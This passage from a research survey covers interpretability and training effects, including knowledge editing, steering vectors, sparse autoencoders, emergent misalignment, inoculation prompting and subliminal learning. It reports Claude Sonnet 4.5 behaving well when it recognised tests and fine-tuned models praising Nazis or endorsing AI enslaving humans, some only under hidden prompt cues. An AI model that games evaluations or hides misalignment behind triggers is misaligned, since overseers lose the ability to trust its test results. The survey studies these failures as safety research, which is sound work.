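| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a second network that predicts the weight changes | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME made the chosen change and did little harm to neighbouring facts, which is close to what control means here. But after an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also generated the claim that he had invented the first vaccine. Human readers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from the model with limited fine-tuning. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it outputs for Seattle.

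### Where the fact sits and where the edit works

The success of ROME seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds the right place to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If tracing does find the right place, a fact it locates in layer 6 should be easier to rewrite by editing layer 6 than a fact it locates in layer 18.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability causal tracing restored. They also measured how much a ROME edit in that layer raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the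 variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. The average edit achieved 99% of the possible rise at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for a fact's location to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance, in an artificial task that added the same noise to the prompt as causal tracing does.

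Both papers can be right because tracing and editing are different interventions. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact when it answers normally, while an edit only has to add a signal at some layer that is strong enough to override that fact. Suppose layer 6 adds 5 points to the score of "Seattle" over "Paris", and the other layers add nothing. Tracing will pick out layer 6, but an edit that subtracts 10 points in layer 3 or layer 9 will also change the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. That conjecture remains a hypothesis, because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones and a transformer's layers can't be swapped freely.

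Causal tracing did help researchers design an editing method. Its average results drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. However, the results for a particular fact don't help researchers choose which layer to edit. Some later users skip causal tracing altogether. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME at a software package's default layer. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts on models with at most 6 billion parameters, so location might matter more for other kinds of knowledge.

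### Adding a direction to the activations

Developers usually want to change something broader than one fact, such as how readily a model flatters people. Many interpretability researchers assume that a model represents a concept like this as a direction in its activations. Steering adds a vector w in that direction while the model runs, so that an activation x becomes x + αw, where α sets the strength. The simplest way to find w is to average the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtract the average on texts that don't.

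This difference in means requires somebody to name the concept and collect examples. Sparse autoencoders are attractive because they look for directions without being told what to find. An autoencoder's encoder turns x into a much longer list z of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

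‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

so the autoencoder has to describe each activation with only a few features. Each feature has its own row of W_dec, which is its direction w. A language model then writes a label for each feature after reading texts that activate it.

To steer with a feature, a researcher can set its activation to a chosen value α, run the decoder, and add back the part of x that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Because the decoder is linear, the result is x + (α − z_f)w, where z_f is the feature's original activation. This is ordinary steering with a vector, so the autoencoder helps only if it finds better directions than averaging does, or useful ones that nobody would have thought to look for.

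### Prompts against vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer tested, it drew 500 concepts from published lists of autoencoder features and gave the supervised methods 144 examples per concept. A language model then gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which is 1.5 for marks of 2, 2 and 1 but zero if any mark is zero.

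They tested detection separately. A detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over four layers, except for full fine-tuning, which they ran only on the smaller model:

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning a small edit to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
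| Full fine-tuning | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

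Asking the model to include the concept worked best, and the margin was larger on the 9-billion-parameter model. Difference in means did better than the autoencoders at both tasks.

The lesson about facts also holds on a larger scale in the table. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation with a threshold, was almost the best detector but nearly useless for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the autoencoder feature that best detected a concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse. A direction can show that a concept is present without being the one that makes the model express it.

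The comparison unfairly favours prompting, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The autoencoders' features also came with automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas, so some of the low scores may reflect bad labels.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up that suspicion. They labelled autoencoder features of the larger Gemma model by matching them to the tags that people put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though not as well as prompting.

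This is good evidence that the first test underrated the autoencoders, but it doesn't show that they match LoRA. The comparison uses LoRA's score on the original concepts, and the new labels were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher with them. The method also loses some of the appeal of autoencoders because people have to supply the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than in production. For example, if turning up a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right.

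### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested autoencoders on a task closer to safety. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. Some of the roughly 4,000 training prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. Others put a harmful request in a harmless context, such as a question about how many words the request has. The main test used about 3,900 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless contexts that had not appeared in training.

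They expected autoencoders to do well on this test. A classifier built from a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than a probe that uses every number in the activation. The results went the other way:

- Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A classifier with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data.
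- With about 20 features, a classifier fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probes.

Linear probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when the team trained them on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt, apparently because the rebuilt activations had lost some of the information that mattered. Smith and colleagues can't say whether the model lacks a single concept of harmful intent or the autoencoder failed to learn it.

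The autoencoders helped the team check its data by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. A classifier could have relied on these differences instead of detecting harm. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods did about as well at spotting such accidental patterns, so even this task may not need an autoencoder. The DeepMind team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, although it expects them to remain useful for investigating puzzling failures.

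### Steering against a change in character

The best results for steering so far come from simple vectors. In *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper, Runjin Chen and colleagues start from a written description of a trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. They have a language model write instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, collect the target model's answers under both, and take the difference between its mean activations in the two sets. How far an activation lies along this vector gives a running measure of the trait. When they fine-tuned small open models on various datasets, changes in behaviour correlated strongly with shifts along these vectors. They could also flag training examples likely to cause a shift before training on them.

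The vectors can also prevent the shift if researchers add the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The taxi network shows why this can work. Suppose its weights are u = v = 1 and a faulty batch of records adds one euro to every two-euro fare. Ordinary training would raise the weights until u + v = 3. If the developer adds one euro to the network's output during training, the error is zero and the weights don't change. Removing the extra euro afterwards leaves the correct fare. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding the vector during training preserved the models' general abilities better than steering against the trait after training did.

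This comes close to the standard set for control, since the researchers choose a trait, predict from an internal measurement that it will change, and stop the change with few side effects. They don't need to know how the model computes flattery, but someone must first suspect flattery. SteerRM likewise required its developers to suspect a bias towards formatting.

### A test that stopped working

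*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, describes an example from a frontier model. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When a team led by Jack Lindsey found a vector associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

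This result matters because, as models improve, they may also recognise better-written behavioural tests as tests. The natural way to rule out that the subtraction simply disturbed the model is to compare it with subtracting a random vector of the same size. Subtracting the vector improved the test but didn't change the model's tendencies, so developers still had to find another way to reduce the 8% rate. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

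### What each camp makes of the record

Nanda's team presents the episode as a model for how to work. The team used to aim for near-complete reverse engineering of networks. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations from few features. The team now thinks it learned little from this, because nobody knew what a smaller but non-zero error would allow people to do. It now ties each project to a proxy task, a measurable problem whose solution would be evidence of progress towards safe advanced AI. It also practises "method minimalism", in which researchers try prompting, probes and steering first and design something more complex only if those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had worked better than complex methods on the Claude model. In the introduction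 to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

Defenders of the ambitious programme interpret the same record differently. One researcher commented under the DeepMind post that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how a major scientific discovery will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. A field that funds only projects expected to be useful within ten years would rarely make such discoveries. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental work. yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach pursues two aims without committing to either, and that researchers should "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

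The pragmatic camp has the stronger argument about present tools. If autoencoders gave a large advantage, researchers should have found more tasks where they clearly beat a probe or a prompt. We can conclude less about complete explanations, because nobody has had one for a language model to compare with other methods. Nanda's team accepts that ambitious reverse engineering might still work with more time and investment.

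Proxy tasks also don't test whether a method can find concepts that nobody has named. Prompts, probes and persona vectors all require a person to name the concept first, and AxBench gave its methods a list of concepts to express. The strongest reason to want a theory was to address failures that nobody has thought of. Autoencoders were supposed to help by listing concepts without a person naming them first, which is harder to score. The brackets that the DeepMind team found are a small example.

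### Whether mechanism is the wrong level

A more basic objection is that people care about what a model does, so they should study and train its behaviour directly instead of, for example, looking for the circuit behind a lie. Prompting did best on AxBench, and it requires no knowledge of the model's interior. One commenter on the DeepMind post called the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable", having left interpretability out of a research agenda on machine learning safety years earlier.

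The objection is sound for many everyday problems. If a prompt reliably produces the right tone, nobody needs to know which layer handles tone. The objection fails when behaviour during testing no longer predicts behaviour elsewhere, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An internal measurement showed that the behavioural result of zero was weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. But the vector that Anthropic subtracted falls between the two levels, because it is internal but represents something as broad as awareness of being tested. The team could use it without tracing a circuit.

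Mechanistic interpretability also lacks agreed definitions of its basic units. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model contains one true set of concepts for an autoencoder to find. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If two autoencoders find different features in the same model, a researcher can't tell whether a failed intervention targeted the wrong feature or one that never existed.

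Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics, a first-principles study of training, will "help put solid foundations beneath" interpretability, and they list a formal definition of a feature among their open problems. Such a theory might define a feature as something that training can be shown to build, and a circuit as a set of weights that grow together. These definitions wouldn't depend on the tool a researcher uses to look for them. In their network with 200 hidden units, for example, the weights clustered around three directions, which can be identified as features without an autoencoder. But the theorists knew what to look for because they had built the three-unit network that the larger one imitated. Nobody has a list of the directions that a language model should learn from its text.

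## Narrow training with broad effects that nobody predicted

Two results from 2025 suggest that researchers also could not predict what a few thousand extra training examples would do to a finished model, though this should be easier than predicting what a model will learn in pre-training. Researchers have since proposed several explanations for each result, some of which led to testable predictions.

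### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they were studying how well models can describe themselves and found the effect by accident. The fine-tuned model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, so they asked it about other things. In reply to ordinary questions, it praised Nazis, wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. They called this emergent misalignment, and compared several versions of the model:

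| Training of the model | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| No extra training | almost none |
| Insecure code | 20% on eight selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| Secure code for the same requests | no broad misalignment |
| The same insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | no broad misalignment in these tests |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | far fewer than with insecure code |

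The lower figure for insecure code is the fairer one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers fixed the larger set of 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The teaching condition is the most informative control because its answers contain the same flawed code, so bad code alone doesn't produce the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model generalises from what the answers imply about their writer's intentions.

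Before they published, they also asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in. According to their summary, quoted in Boing Boing (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is much better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they would have guessed the results. But the respondents rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so we can't tell from the survey how wrong their forecasts would have been.

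The effect is real but varies with the model and the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. Other training data can misalign much smaller models. Researchers who used bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports got harmful answers about 40% of the time, including from models with 14 billion parameters.

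Training on harmless data can also cause misalignment. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, reports misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, compared with the 4.0% another group had found after training on misaligned code. Such small percentages should be read with some caution, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

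### A toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and measured which ones became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and kept the ten that changed its behaviour most. The strongest responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

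Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from human text during pre-training. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who gives such advice, because this makes the answers in the fine-tuning data more probable and so lowers the loss. Strengthening that character also changes how the model behaves in other situations.

This explanation came after the original result, but it led to a new finding. When the team varied the share of bad examples, activation of the toxic persona feature rose with as little as 5% bad examples, although their tests still found no misalignment. Harmful answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained on a mix with 5% insecure code do misbehave when a prompt asks them to format the answer as a Python string. The two groups mixed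 in different harmless data, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the rise in the feature reflected a change that ordinary tests missed.

This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders, because nobody had to name a toxic persona before the search. But the researchers had to know that the models were misaligned, because they used that behaviour to choose among the features. The method also gives a warning only after a model has been trained.

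### One direction or several

A simpler explanation is that misalignment is a single direction in a model's activations. Soligo and colleagues computed the difference between a model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Models fine-tuned on different bad datasets gave similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). If the explanation is right, removing the direction found in one model should also reduce misalignment in another model fine-tuned from the same base.

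*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that this did not hold for data in a different format. In one open model, Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on medical advice gave harmful answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the medical-advice direction reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. The directions from the original datasets probably agreed so well because those datasets were all collections of advice.

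Li and colleagues think that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest near the training data. To test this, they ran 822 chat prompts through each model before fine-tuning and measured how far the activations lay from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

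This is nearly a forecast, but they sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 before computing the correlation, and they reported the layer that gave the best result. A real forecast would require choosing the layer in advance. Distance also stopped being predictive when they paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to it, even though such changes could make the answers much more or less harmful. And it ranks prompts for a model already known to become misaligned, so a developer can't use it to decide which datasets to avoid.

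They also argue against the persona account, because models they simply instructed to be evil showed almost no link with distance on average (−0.08). But the correlation was −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma, so I would not put much weight on the average. The OpenAI team found that different datasets strengthen different features and lead to different kinds of bad behaviour, and never claimed that fine-tuning activates one persona equally everywhere.

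### Why the broad change is easier to learn

None of this explains why training doesn't teach the model to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. A toy model with two weights gives one possible reason. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad answers is 3g + c on coding questions and 3g on all others. The weight g stands for something like a persona, which pre-training has already connected to many behaviours, and c affects only coding questions. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning raises the tendency on coding questions to 1.

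The slope for g is three times the slope for c, so gradient descent moves g three times as far and stops at g = 0.3, c = 0.1. The tendency on all other questions is then 0.9. The narrow solution, g = 0 and c = 1, fits the data just as well, but the weights would have to move about three times as far to reach it. Singular learning theory could also favour the broad solution if that solution had a lower local learning coefficient than the narrow one.

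Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This fits Soligo and colleagues' argument, though a failed search is weak evidence that no such solutions exist.

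The timing fits less well. In the toy model, the broad change starts with the first step. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps and found that misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. They counted a model as safe if it showed no statistically significant loss of alignment, so they could have missed a small early change, which may explain part of the gap. But a good theory of the broad solution should predict when it appears, and this one doesn't predict that correctly.

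### Forecasts from reading the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well forecasters can predict such effects before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to test for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. Each forecaster saw some of the data and a description of the model, then gave the probability that a particular failure would increase. Like the detection score in *AxBench*, which ranked texts, the score measures how well the forecasts rank cases where the failure increased above cases where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

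When Chen and colleagues simply asked leading language models for a forecast, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built system scored 0.80 on stronger models and datasets it had not seen. It uses a language model to read the data and rate how coherently the data push towards each failure. A simple regression then combines those ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the model being trained showed it before training.

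The regression relies mostly on the highest rating for any failure, whichever failure it is predicting. Chen and colleagues included that number because, on the persona account, data that strongly encourage one vice should encourage others. So the account contributed to a prediction that succeeded on new cases, even if nobody derived that prediction from a theory of training.

The forecasts are still only modestly accurate. The failures increased in about 22% of the test cases. Always predicting 22% would give an average squared error of 0.172, compared with 0.134 for the system. The benchmark covers only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and its multiple-choice questions may not reflect how models behave in open conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the system to remove suspicious examples from real chat data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but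 it was unclear whether they improved in longer conversations.

### Remedies that hide the problem

The quickest remedy is more training. The OpenAI team took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the original fine-tuning early, which avoided misalignment in five of their seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Researchers found both remedies by trial and error, although the first is easier to understand if fine-tuning mainly strengthened a persona that a few good examples can weaken again.

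Inoculation prompting has more of a rationale. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) left the insecure code unchanged but added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, then removed it after training. The models still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer harmful answers to other questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction already makes bad answers likely, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behavior. Adding a persona vector during fine-tuning works in much the same way.

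*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, describes this with a simple mathematical model. Roughly, suppose the training data always show a bad trait, and an instruction makes the AI show it 90% of the time before training. Training then has to add only 10 percentage points. If 80% of that increase carries over to prompts without the instruction, the trait will appear in 8% of responses to those prompts. If the instruction produced the trait only 20% of the time, the figure would be 64%. The mathematical model therefore predicts that instructions that bring out the trait more strongly before training will suppress it better afterwards, and the paper's experiments support this.

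In another test of the idea, Tan and colleagues taught a small model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish, then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. When they trained it with the instruction "You are Bob", it learned the capitals but not the Spanish, as they expected. "You are Alice" should have done the reverse, but its effect was much weaker. They also found that an instruction mentioning malice worked better than one that only mentioned evil, which their explanation doesn't predict.

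Dubiński and colleagues then showed that these remedies can leave misalignment that surfaces mainly when the prompt contains a certain cue. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the usual questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 25% of the time when the prompt asked for a Python string.

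The toy model behaves the same way. If the data also require good answers to ordinary questions, g must be zero, which leaves only the narrow solution, c = 1. The model then passes every test without code.

More training on harmless data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. After 10,000 examples of helpful chat, models still gave harmful answers in 0.41% of cases with the coding format, about ten times the rate without it. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching control, which had looked harmless, gave harmful answers in 7.1% of cases when the prompt mentioned preparing a class. Inoculated models misbehaved under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and in one experiment even an instruction with the opposite meaning brought back the trait.

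Tan and colleagues had suggested that inoculated models might learn to show the trait only when something triggers it, but nobody seems to have predicted that the opposite instruction would be a trigger. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models. Dubiński and colleagues found fewer hidden triggers when a model trained on its own answers or on written reasoning, which is closer to what Anthropic does, but some remained.

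Newer variants try to confine the instruction's effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a removable set of weights trained to show the bad trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) omits the instruction from a small set of clean examples, so that the model also learns how to behave without it.

### A love of cats in lists of numbers

In all these experiments, a reader could at least see something odd in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case, which they called subliminal learning, where a reader would see nothing odd. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose cats more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

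Other researchers have reproduced subliminal learning in small open models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical setup, with 10,000 number sequences for training and 50 questions to test for the trait. Subliminal learning can spread misalignment as well as harmless preferences.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this should happen, and its core takes only a few lines. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. For any input, let J be the table of slopes that says how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

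Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is the learning rate. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes entry by entry and add up the results, which gives their inner product:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as one that rewards loving cats, the student's step can't raise that loss, as long as both steps are small enough. The training loss for language models adds a weighting between Jᵀ and J, which doesn't affect the sign.

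The taxi network gives a numerical example. The teacher is the version fine-tuned on one jam ride, and it charges 2 euros for the jam instead of 11. A student starts from u = v = 1 and learns only the teacher's fare for ordinary rides, 1.02 euros. Both of its weights fall to 0.51, and its fare for the jam drops to 5.61 euros. This is more than halfway to the teacher's fare, even though the student was not trained on any jam rides.

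### Students with different starting weights

The proof works only if the teacher and student start from the same network. Otherwise, the gap between their outputs also includes the difference between their starting networks, and the proof no longer produces a square. A taxi student that starts from u = v = 0.25 charges 0.50 euros for an ordinary ride, so copying the teacher raises both of its weights to 0.51. Its fare for the jam then rises from 2.75 euros to 5.61, further from the teacher's 2.

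The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for unrelated models, and traits should pass between them much less reliably. Experiments support this. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the original finding as transfer that works as long as both models share a base, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes transfer as most consistent in that case. This is a real success for the mathematics of training, and it gives developers a simple precaution against unwanted transfer. They can avoid training a model on the output of a suspect model with the same base. But the theorem appeared together with the experiments, so it provided no advance warning of the effect.

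The theorem also explains less about the experiments than it seems to. An inner product of almost zero would satisfy it, so it can't predict how strongly a student will prefer cats. Most teachers also get their trait from an instruction, which leaves their weights identical to the student's. Δ_T is then zero, and the theorem doesn't directly apply.

Blank and colleagues partly closed this gap by showing that an instruction given to the teacher acts much like a steering vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a vector in a similar direction. Adding a vector to a layer has the same effect as changing that layer's offsets, which are weights too, so roughly the same algebra applies.

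*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several rival explanations, including links between particular tokens and patterns across whole sequences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, which trains only added weights. That would not contradict the theorem, which sets no minimum size for the effect, but the theorem would then leave out whatever makes the effect large enough to notice.

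*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits along with the teacher's trait. This is plausible because the algebra covers the whole change in the teacher, not only the trait researchers test for. When each student teaches the next, a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly.

Filtering the data by content can't reliably stop this, and a forecaster like the one Chen and colleagues built wouldn't flag a list of numbers. Inspecting the student may work better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes how to identify the acquired trait by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions that represent words in the base model. This method doesn't need the training data or a guess about the teacher. However, most experiments use teachers that like the thing in question, so they can't show whether a student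 has learned to love cats or has only become more likely to mention them.

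## Proofs that prediction or control is impossible

Some researchers claim to have proved that no theory could reliably predict what advanced AI systems will do or guarantee that they stay safe. Most of them rely on a theorem about computer programs that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### One procedure for every program

A yes-or-no question about what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a file, may have different answers for different programs. If it does, then by Rice's theorem no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the code itself, such as how long it is.

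The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program and input. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

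Now suppose a procedure could tell whether any program ever deletes a file. To find out whether a program M stops on an input i, we could write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run M on i in a sealed simulation and ignore the output.
2. Delete a file.

No procedure can predict, for every program, whether it will delete a file. If one existed, we could apply it to a new program that runs any given program M and then deletes a file. The new program deletes the file only if M stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for other behaviours if we replace the instruction to delete a file.

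*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. The paper assumes we already have a function that correctly classifies any given output as acceptable or unacceptable. Even with that function, no procedure can determine for every AI program whether all its outputs are acceptable.

Many predictions remain possible. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions against reading the theorem as a claim about any particular function. For example, if M only prints "hello", the two-instruction program will clearly delete a file. A procedure can also avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "don't know".

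Developers can also build only systems that are easy to check. Melo and colleagues describe a network that always stops and sends each output to a judge, a program that replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. Every output of the combined system then passes the judge's check, whatever the network computes, though writing the judge is the hard part.

### The cost of checking a network

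A network that runs through its layers once always stops, so Rice's theorem does not rule out predicting its behavior. In principle, one could test it on every input, but there are too many inputs to do this in practice, even for small images. A CIFAR-10 photograph takes 24,576 bits to store, so there are 2^24,576 possible photographs.

Verifiers are programs that prove properties of networks. They usually check whether any input in a stated region leads to a forbidden output. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and the check is easy. But 300 units have 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

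The verifier can often rule out most of them. For example, if a unit receives x − y + 3, and x and y both lie between 0 and 1, its input is at least 2 and the unit is always on. The verifier then only has to consider separate cases for units that might switch within the region.

In the worst case, too many units might switch. The problem is NP-complete, which means a forbidden input is easy to check once found, but no known method always finds one in a reasonable time. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is NP-complete even with a single layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repairs flaws in earlier proofs of NP-completeness. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), some versions are harder still for networks with rounded numbers, as on real hardware.

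Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems that current verifiers attempt. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer. These are some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Question for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Do all points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the right class? |
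| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Does the advice to turn obey a given rule? |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Can changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 change the label? |
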